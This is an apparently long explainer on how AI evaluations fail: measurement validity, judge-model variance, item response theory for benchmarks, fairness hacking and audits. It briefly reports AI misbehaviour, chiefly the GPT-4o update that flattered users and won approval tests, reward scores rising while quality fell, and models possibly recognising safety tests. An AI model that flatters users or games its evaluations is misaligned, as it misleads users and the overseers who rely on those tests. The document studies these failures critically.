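**Consequential validity** concerns what happens when people use the measure. The agency declares the model fair and lets it stop payments automatically. Wrongly flagged people in both groups lose income, but those with irregular work have less savings and are more likely to miss their rent. The agency had counted every error as equally harmful and tested the model without considering how staff would use it.

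Most of these checks reuse data the agency already has, but the outside review costs money and the complaints take a year to arrive. No single check is conclusive, so the agency has to weigh all the evidence together.

### Adding up the errors

In the terms of survey research, the wrong fraud findings are errors of measurement, and the lack of winter claimants is an error of representation. The textbook chapter Bit by Bit's *The total survey error framework* presents the framework that covers both as a sum:

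total survey error = representation errors + measurement errors.

Schenk and colleagues use this framework to trace unfairness in a model back to its training data. They also use a newer version, Total Data Quality, which extends to data not collected for research. Wagner applies it to data such as labelled photographs and administrative records in *What is data quality and how to enhance it in research*.

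Errors that push a measure in opposite directions can partly cancel. Suppose the true false positive rate for irregular workers is 9%. Wrong fraud findings lower the measured rate by four percentage points, and an excess of claims from one difficult region raises it by three, so the agency reports 8%. If it fixes only the regional imbalance, it will report 5%, which is further from the true rate. An evaluator should therefore look for both kinds of error before correcting either.

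The framework lists the possible errors, but an evaluator needs a second source of information to estimate how large they are. *An empirical total survey error decomposition using data combination* did this for surveys about two large US government benefit programmes. It combined data sources to estimate separately the errors from people the surveys failed to cover, unanswered questions and wrong answers.

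*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies the approach to tests in which one language model grades another. Evaluators usually pick one judge model and one wording of its instructions, then calculate a standard error that reflects only the choice of questions. Messing had three judge models grade 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and estimated how much each part of the procedure contributed to the variance of the average score.

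| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Some judges are stricter overall | 43.8% |
| Responses differ from one another | 20.8% |
| Judges disagree about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Judges react differently to the wording | 12.4% |
| Everything else | 6.3% |

Grading more responses reduces only the variance in the second and third rows and perhaps some of that in the last, so more than half of the total variance would remain even with unlimited responses. In Messing's tests of safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the real uncertainty was about two to three times as large as an evaluator would have reported.

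Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Running every combination, with five wordings and eight repeats, cost 120 times the original amount and reduced the error by only another 5%. A small pilot can show where the extra money would help. But as Messing notes, the method measures reliability, not whether the judges are right. If all three judges made the same mistake, they would produce a narrow range around a wrong answer.

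### What each question contributes

An average gives every question the same weight, though some reveal much more than others about the model answering them. Item response theory (IRT), a method from psychological testing, estimates how informative each question is. In a common version, the probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ))).

Here *θ*ᵢ is the model's ability and *b*ⱼ is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of being right. The third number, *a*ⱼ, is the question's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability. Software estimates all three numbers together from a table of which models got which questions right. The following three questions all have a difficulty of 0.

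| Discrimination | Weak model (*θ* = −1) | Average model (*θ* = 0) | Strong model (*θ* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| −1 | 73% | 50% | 27% |

A right answer to some benchmark questions is good evidence of a strong model, while a right answer to others is only weak evidence. If strong models do worse than weak ones on a question, the answer key is often wrong, so correct answers are marked as errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions to look for wrong labels.

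In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) look for questions with unusual patterns of answers and pass them to experts. On nine widely used benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions were faulty. The method assumes that a benchmark measures a single ability, so it could wrongly flag a sound question that depends on some other ability.

### BenchMIRT

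The research institute Ai2 dropped that assumption in September 2026. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* lets each question depend on more than one ability. With two, a standard formula is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ − *d*))),

where *d* reflects the question's difficulty. If *a*₁ is large and *a*₂ is close to zero, the question measures only the first ability.

Ai2 applied the method to 100 language models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six for general reasoning and ten for safety. The software had no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. It found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning, and found the same two each time the team repeated the analysis from scratch. Most but not all of the benchmarks matched their stated purpose.

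| Questions | Intended to test | Pattern found |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Social bias | Mostly general reasoning |
| WMDP | Dangerous knowledge | More reasoning than safety, in reverse |
| WildJailbreak, harmful prompts | Refusing harmful requests | Mostly safety |
| WildJailbreak, harmless prompts | Not refusing needlessly | Mostly general reasoning |
| HarmBench, standard and contextual | Refusing harmful requests | Mostly safety |
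| HarmBench, copyright | Refusing to copy protected text | Much weaker link to safety |

The BBQ result supports the criticism that this bias test partly measures reading comprehension. A model gets credit on WMDP for refusing to provide dangerous knowledge or for lacking it. Models that reason better tend to score lower, so a model can look safe because it lacks knowledge.

A single WildJailbreak score could hide a large difference in safety. Suppose one model refuses 95% of harmful prompts and answers 60% of harmless ones, while another refuses 70% and answers 85%. If harmful and harmless prompts count equally, both models score 77.5%, though the second complies with six times as many harmful prompts.

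Ai2 points out that mixed signals don't necessarily make a benchmark flawed. Its method can find only abilities that the chosen questions measure, so a different set of benchmarks might produce different dimensions. The results are also correlations across models, so if the companies with the strongest models also train hardest against social bias, BBQ scores will rise with reasoning ability even if the questions require little reasoning. And if every model behaves better because it recognises a safety test, the analysis has no unaffected model to compare them with.

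BenchMIRT also has little information about each question. It has 100 models and more than 34,000 questions, whereas a school exam may have thousands of pupils and 50 questions. The two-ability formula has three numbers to estimate for each question, from at most 100 answers. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested four estimation methods used in recent benchmark studies, under 18,000 simulated conditions based on six real benchmarks. The traditional methods could become impossible to run on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and question statistics when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a normal distribution. The paper covered only single-ability formulas, so it did not test BenchMIRT itself, but adding a second ability gives the software more to estimate from the same answers.

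### Proposals for a science of evaluation

Several groups want evaluators to check measures this way routinely, but they start in different places. Wallach and colleagues start with the concept and distinguish four levels: the broad idea, an explicit definition, the instruments that measure it, and the resulting numbers. The benefits agency skipped the definition and went straight from a broad idea of fairness to a test file and a formula. Wallach and colleagues find the same omission in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks of stereotyping. Without an explicit definition, the crowdworkers who helped create them had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation counts as a stereotype. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) makes the same criticism of evaluations that go straight from a vague concept to labelling instructions.

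*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) starts with the claim that someone wants to make. A model's success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that it can solve linear algebra problems from a textbook. It is weak evidence that the model reasons like a human expert, because human reasoning also includes common sense and adaptability. The further a claim goes beyond what the test measured, the more evidence it needs.

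Salaudeen and colleagues criticise the concept-first approach because it can lead evaluators to throw away a score that is imperfect but still useful. The agency's zero gap, for instance, supports a narrow claim about error rates among last summer's claimants, judged by investigators' findings, even though it doesn't show that the model is fair. They also consider it impractical to design a new evaluation for every claim. Their approach suits buyers, who usually have to work with published scores. The agency would do better to start with a definition of fairness, because it can design its own test and the narrow claim isn't enough for its decision.

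According to Messing, NIST's 2026 statistical guidance divides the variation in scores into differences between questions and differences between repeated answers to the same question. Its methods could show whether one model's lead over another on BBQ is more than luck, which even a careful definition of bias would not. But they would not reveal that BBQ partly measures reading, so the proposals work best together.

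### Whether the checks change decisions

Some checks have prompted action. OpenAI's audits led it to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommending SWE-bench Pro. The comparison of medical costs with chronic conditions led the software's manufacturer to repeat the analysis on its own data.

Other studies provide weaker evidence because they show that conclusions can change, but not that a company would have bought or released a different model. Messing cites a re-analysis in which researchers reached wrong conclusions on 31% of hypotheses tested with language-model labels when they varied the model or prompt. Messing also cites a study in which removing 0.003% of the votes on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, changed which model ranked first.

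These examples are also easier to notice than cases in which a check found a problem and nobody acted. Wallach and colleagues caution that better measurements won't necessarily improve how people develop, use or regulate AI. They note that, as social scientists have repeatedly seen, understanding a problem better does not automatically lead to better policy.

Checking benchmarks may matter more now that some laws refer to them. Salaudeen and colleagues point to Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which lists benchmarks among the indicators of whether a model poses a systemic risk. A benchmark that doesn't measure risk could put a model in the wrong category and subject it to the wrong obligations.

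### A check for every check

A sceptic can object that every check needs another check. The agency tested its fairness score against reviewers' findings, but the reviewers can also be wrong, and so can anyone who tests the reviewers. Evaluations of language models already have such layers. In one system, a model grades other models on nine aspects of their thinking, with six judgements for each. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) examines whether that grading system is valid.

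The objection isn't decisive, because a check can be useful without being perfect. Two imperfect checks can together catch many faults if they tend to miss different ones. Suppose each check misses a certain fault 30% of the time. If their failures are independent, both miss it 9% of the time. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both miss it about 20% of the time, and if they always fail together, the second check adds nothing.

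Adding more language models as judges is therefore a poor way to stop the regress, since they often make the same mistakes. *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) reports that the errors of more capable models are more strongly correlated. Bank statements, upheld complaints and a deliberately broken model are better checks on the agency's score, because each would fail for a different reason.

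An evaluator can stop when another check is unlikely to change the decision. If three unrelated checks have found that the fraud model treats irregular workers worse, the agency can stop automatically cutting off their payments without waiting for a fourth. It is harder to decide whether a measure is good enough to justify approving a model. Wallach and colleagues say there is no definitive answer, but that higher stakes call for stronger evidence. Sensitivity analysis can help by showing how wrong the labels would have to be to overturn the result.

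### Keeping up with new models

Jacobs and Wallach accept that these checks can take a long time. Developers release new models every few months, and scores on SWE-bench Pro rose so fast that they would have had little room left to improve by the end of a year-long validation study.

Statistical methods that flag suspect questions can save some of that time. If 5% of a benchmark's questions are faulty, experts who review 100 at random will find about five bad ones. If they reviewed 100 flagged questions instead, they would find 84 bad ones at the best precision Truong and colleagues achieved, but they would not know how many others the method had missed.

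Evaluators can also ask fewer questions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses answers from 192 models to more than 5,000 questions in eight benchmarks, including tests of harmful compliance, needless refusals and truthfulness. It reports predicting a model's performance from 1% to 3% of the questions. Scoring each new model takes less work with a shorter test, but because the test predicts the full test's result, it also reproduces any systematic error in that result.

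Much of the work on a benchmark doesn't have to be repeated for every model. An error in the answer key affects the test for every model, and a clear definition of fraud can serve for years. Other evidence goes out of date because a new model may have seen the questions in training or may recognise the test more often than its predecessor did, so the evaluator has to check for both again.

Checks that depend on later outcomes are the hardest to speed up. If the benefits agency replaces its fraud model every three months, a year of complaints will cover four models, three of which it no longer uses. The agency could replace the model less often, or try each new one in a few offices and keep investigators in charge of stopping payments until enough complaints and appeals have come in.

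## Incentives, ignored warnings and failures no test could catch

The benefits agency's checks work only if the agency wants to know what they show. A company that needs a good score to sell its product may not look hard for faults in the score, and managers who learn of a fault may release the product anyway. Other failures appear only after months of use, so no test before release can catch them. If most serious failures happen in these ways, the choice of measurement is not the main reason they go undetected.

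### When a score becomes the target

Suppose a company judges its customer-service chatbot by users' approval ratings. A month's work on accuracy raises both helpfulness and approval by one point. A month spent training the chatbot to flatter users raises approval by three points but lowers helpfulness by one. While the engineers work only on accuracy, a three-point rise in approval reflects a three-point gain in helpfulness. Once the company pays bonuses for approval, the engineers can earn more by working on flattery, and the same rise then reflects a one-point loss in helpfulness.

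This pattern, known as Goodhart's law, doesn't require anyone to cheat. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. Bajaj cites experiments in which the reward model's score kept rising after a more trusted measure of quality had begun to fall.

*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Luz de Araujo, 2024) reviews how researchers handle the risk of specification overfitting, in which developers improve a specification metric at the expense of accuracy or other requirements. Specification metrics are numbers used alongside the usual accuracy score to represent requirements such as fairness or robustness. For example, a classifier that gives every input the same answer is perfectly robust to altered inputs but useless.

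The review covers 74 heavily cited papers from 2018 to mid-2023. Of these, 62 tried to improve a specification metric, and 16 of those used at most a single accuracy figure to check for side effects. Only two of the 74 both compared several specification metrics and looked closely at performance on the main task. Fifty-nine papers gave no advice on how developers should use the metric. The review shows that researchers rarely looked for the problem, but it doesn't measure how often the problem occurred.

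The incentive grows when a law adopts the metric. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a system that meets an official technical standard also meets the related legal requirement, unless someone shows otherwise. Luz de Araujo points out that this assumes every requirement has an accurate metric and that changing a system to pass does no harm elsewhere.

### Picking the test that passes

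A developer can also change the test instead of the model. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. They trained a simple model on a US survey of medical spending to predict how much care people would use, then compared its treatment of Black and white people on 12 fairness metrics. Four metrics indicated bias against white people and eight indicated bias against Black people. Because common definitions of fairness can conflict, a developer who calculates all 12 can often find a favorable one to report.

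The choice of which attributes to test also affects whether a gap is significant. In the same data, the true positive rates of the two racial groups differed by 12.1 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 23.8), which was just significant. The data also recorded 133 other yes-or-no attributes. Correcting for all 134 comparisons widened the interval to between −9.3 and 33.4 points, so the gap was no longer significant.

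That correction is right for someone who searched all 134 attributes for a gap. But a developer who was asked only about race could also test 133 irrelevant attributes and use the correction to hide an inconvenient result. Meding and Hagendorff therefore want evaluators to choose and justify the attributes and the metric before analysing the data, and eventually to preregister their plans. Preregistration offers less protection if the developer has already analysed the data in private.

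*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that a company can fool auditors by publishing a biased sample of its decisions as proof of fairness. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 400 of 1,000 from group B. If it gives the auditor 200 genuine records from each group, half approvals and half refusals, the auditor will find identical approval rates. If the auditor drew the 200 records from each group at random, the gap would be about 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10.

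*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2018 test in which the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's facial-recognition product, Rekognition, to compare members of the US Congress with a database of mugshots. At the default confidence threshold, Rekognition falsely matched 28 members. Amazon replied that police should use a threshold of 95% or 99%. But its own marketing had used 80% or 85%, and at least one police client said it did not know it needed to change the default. A test at 99% would have produced fewer false matches, but it would not have measured how the product performed as police were using it.

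### Measurement error or its motive

Whether such cases count against the measurement argument depends on what the developer knows. The lender that picked its records knows about the gap and has hidden a failure from the auditor, much like the analyst who found 82.5% and wrote 88.5%. A better metric would not change the lender's motive, and the lender would probably look for another way to pass.

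The engineers who trained their chatbot for approval may honestly believe that it has improved. In that case, the measurement hides the failure from everyone, and the bonus explains how the error grew so large. A better test would help, provided that the company also stopped rewarding the old score. Incentives are therefore an alternative explanation to measurement error when people know about the failure and conceal it, but when their own target misleads them, both are part of the same explanation.

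### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before launching a model update. Automatic tests of abilities and behaviour generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which compared their responses with those of users who didn't have it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. No test used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. The company launched the update because of the good user results, and later called this "the wrong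 call".

The A/B test was a poor way to find the problem because a model trained partly to win users' approval will tend to do well in a test of approval. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

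*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that users in the A/B test were more likely to return to this version every day, a measure that had become important to the company. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to continue conversations and praise the user. The sources disagree about how specific the warning was. Three employees said the team had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy, but OpenAI says hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it.

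Every score passed because no test measured the failure. A suitable test was feasible, since the rival company Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Even without that test, the company could have avoided the launch by heeding the testers it overruled. Commercial incentives help explain why it gave so much weight to daily use and approval.

The lack of a sycophancy test is probably the main reason the launch went ahead. Managers were comparing clear figures with an impression that nobody had quantified, and they reversed the decision within days, once users complained. A bad sycophancy score would have made the launch harder to justify, but it might not have stopped it.

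Measurement error explains much less of what OpenAI did next. The company went back to its March version, one of the recent updates that chief executive Sam Altman had publicly called too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI already knew that some sycophancy remained, though a test might have shown how serious it was.

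OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised that testers' concerns about a model's behaviour could block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. This directly addresses the problem of overruled warnings, but the commercial pressure continued. In October, an internal memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

### Known faults and products that never worked

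People can know about a fault for years without acting on it. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that before the UK Post Office launched its Horizon accounting system in 1999, some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, had discovered that it could show losses that had never happened. A number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew this or should have known it. The people who ran local branches began complaining almost immediately after the launch. The Post Office kept insisting that the data were reliable, and courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people. Bajaj treats Horizon as a measurement failure because auditors took its output as the truth, but the inquiry's findings support a different reading, in which the Post Office had warnings and did not act on them.

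If nobody counted those complaints, the failure may have been undetected in the strict sense that no measurement in use revealed it. But the main obstacle was that the organisation resisted what it had been told. Organisations could resist complaints about other kinds of software in the same way.

Raji and colleagues found similar behaviour among organisations that used AI when they examined 283 incidents from 2012 to 2021 in which someone reported harm from a failure of the technology. New York's transit authority went ahead with a facial-recognition programme after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%. Indiana's governor kept an automated welfare system after denials of applications rose by 54%.

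Other products could never have done what their sellers claimed. Software meant to infer criminality from a face has no plausible basis, and Raji and colleagues argue that predictive policing lacks the accurate crime records it would need. ScaleFactor claimed its AI could replace accountants, but human accountants did most of the work.

Buyers of these products often never asked for a test, so they had no score to mislead them. In 2015, for instance, a testing company used voice recognition to look for cheating in 58,459 English-language exams taken in the UK. It classed 58% of them as invalid and 39% as questionable. Even a quick check would have shown that casting doubt on 97% of exams was implausible. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check the results and did not seek an expert opinion before it began cancelling visas.

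Such cases only partly support the measurement argument. A simple test would have shown that many of the products didn't work. But the buyers made their mistake before choosing any metric, when they assumed that the products worked. Raji and colleagues sort failures by kind but don't count each kind, so their study can't show how common this mistake is compared with the others.

### What a test before release cannot show

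Some uses don't exist when developers write the tests. OpenAI reported that by 2025 people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. It also concluded that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that some problems become clear only in real use.

Harms that people call unforeseeable have sometimes been foreseen. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers looked into Replika, an app that used the company's technology for chatbot companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Testing could therefore have revealed part of the later harm in advance.

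Slow effects are harder to test for. OpenAI and MIT ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily, alongside a survey of more than 4,000 users. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That pattern doesn't show whether heavy use harmed people or people who were already struggling used the chatbot more.

A longer trial would also be hard to finish before the next release. If emotional dependence takes six months to develop, a trial has to last at least that long to detect it. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks. At that rate, the company would replace the tested version at least twice before the trial ended.

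Wide adoption can cause failures that no test of a single product would reveal. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 5% of good applicants. If ten employers use ten unrelated tools with this error rate, almost no good applicant will be wrongly rejected by all ten. If they all use the same tool and it judges an applicant the same way each time, all ten will wrongly reject the same 5% of good applicants. Each tool's error rate is 5% in both cases, so an evaluator would also need to know who else was buying the tool to detect the problem.

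These examples show that feasible measurements made before release cannot catch every failure. But many slow failures become measurable during use, early enough to prevent most of the harm.

### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can choose the metric, threshold and sample, which makes it harder for a developer to pick a test its model will pass. Outside evaluators need access to do this, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means.

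Evaluators also need to arrive early enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before its release misses dangers that arise while the developer is using it internally. Such a test can also miss weaknesses in the company's own monitoring. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. (It has been preparing to do this work, so it has an interest in the outcome.)

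A company can give outside evaluators access and still suppress their warnings. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators have full editorial control and be free to report where they disagree with the company's staff. An outside tester who thought a model "felt" slightly off could then publish that view. The letter also says AI companies should not own the evaluators or make any payment depend on their findings.

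OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

An evaluator who hopes to be invited to test the next model has a reason to be lenient with the current one. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard can't deal with such hopes. He also criticises the standard because its check on employment misses pending job offers.

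Even an independent evaluator with full access can measure the wrong thing. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make evaluation results useful now that major companies have promised access. An evaluator who used BBQ as the only test of social bias would be measuring reading skill as well as bias, even with access to all the company's files.

### Monitoring and incident reports

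Monitoring after release is the best remedy for failures that appear only in use, but it finds only what people look for. OpenAI recognised the problem with the GPT-4o update within two days because flattery is easy to notice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the company was not then searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. After August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

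That figure doesn't show how many people ChatGPT harmed, since some would have been ill anyway. A company could learn more by keeping a random group of users on the old version for several months and comparing them with a group on the new one. If 0.07% of people showed signs of illness with the old version and 0.10% with the new, the company would need about 150,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each group would be about 0.02% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, but far more people than a typical hospital could enrol. The result would still depend on how well the company's software recognised distress.

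Measurements made after release can also be overruled, unless someone has decided in advance what action will follow from them. Bajaj proposes a failure budget, which limits failures per 1,000 requests and gives severe failures more weight. The limit is 1 for decisions such as granting credit and 20 for internal tools. In one example, a credit system has one critical failure, which counts as three, and one serious failure, which counts as two, in 100,000 requests. That is 0.05 per 1,000, or 5% of the budget, although the paper's table gives 50%. A larger weakness of the budget is that it doesn't count silent failures.

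Incident reports can bring together warnings that an organisation would rather dismiss one at a time. An outside body collecting complaints about Horizon could have noticed the pattern while the Post Office was still denying it. Investigators can also identify causes that no score would show. Raji and colleagues describe how, after fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla cars, the US National Transportation Safety Board cited missing safeguards and the companies' "inadequate safety culture".

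### Audits required by law

A law can make a company accept an audit it would otherwise avoid. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The audits start in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster, so nobody knows yet how well they will work.

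Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about such a tool.

The other employers may not have broken the law. It covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it.

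Enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller reported in 2025 that the city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

The audits also have a measurement problem. They compare the rates at which a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, and the law sets no pass mark. Raji and colleagues found that audits of hiring tools mostly check whether selection rates satisfy the four-fifths rule, which says each group's rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. The audits rarely mention whether anyone has shown that the tool can identify good workers. A program that picked one applicant in five at random would select men and women at about the same rate and easily satisfy the rule, but it wouldn't help an employer decide whom to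 hire.
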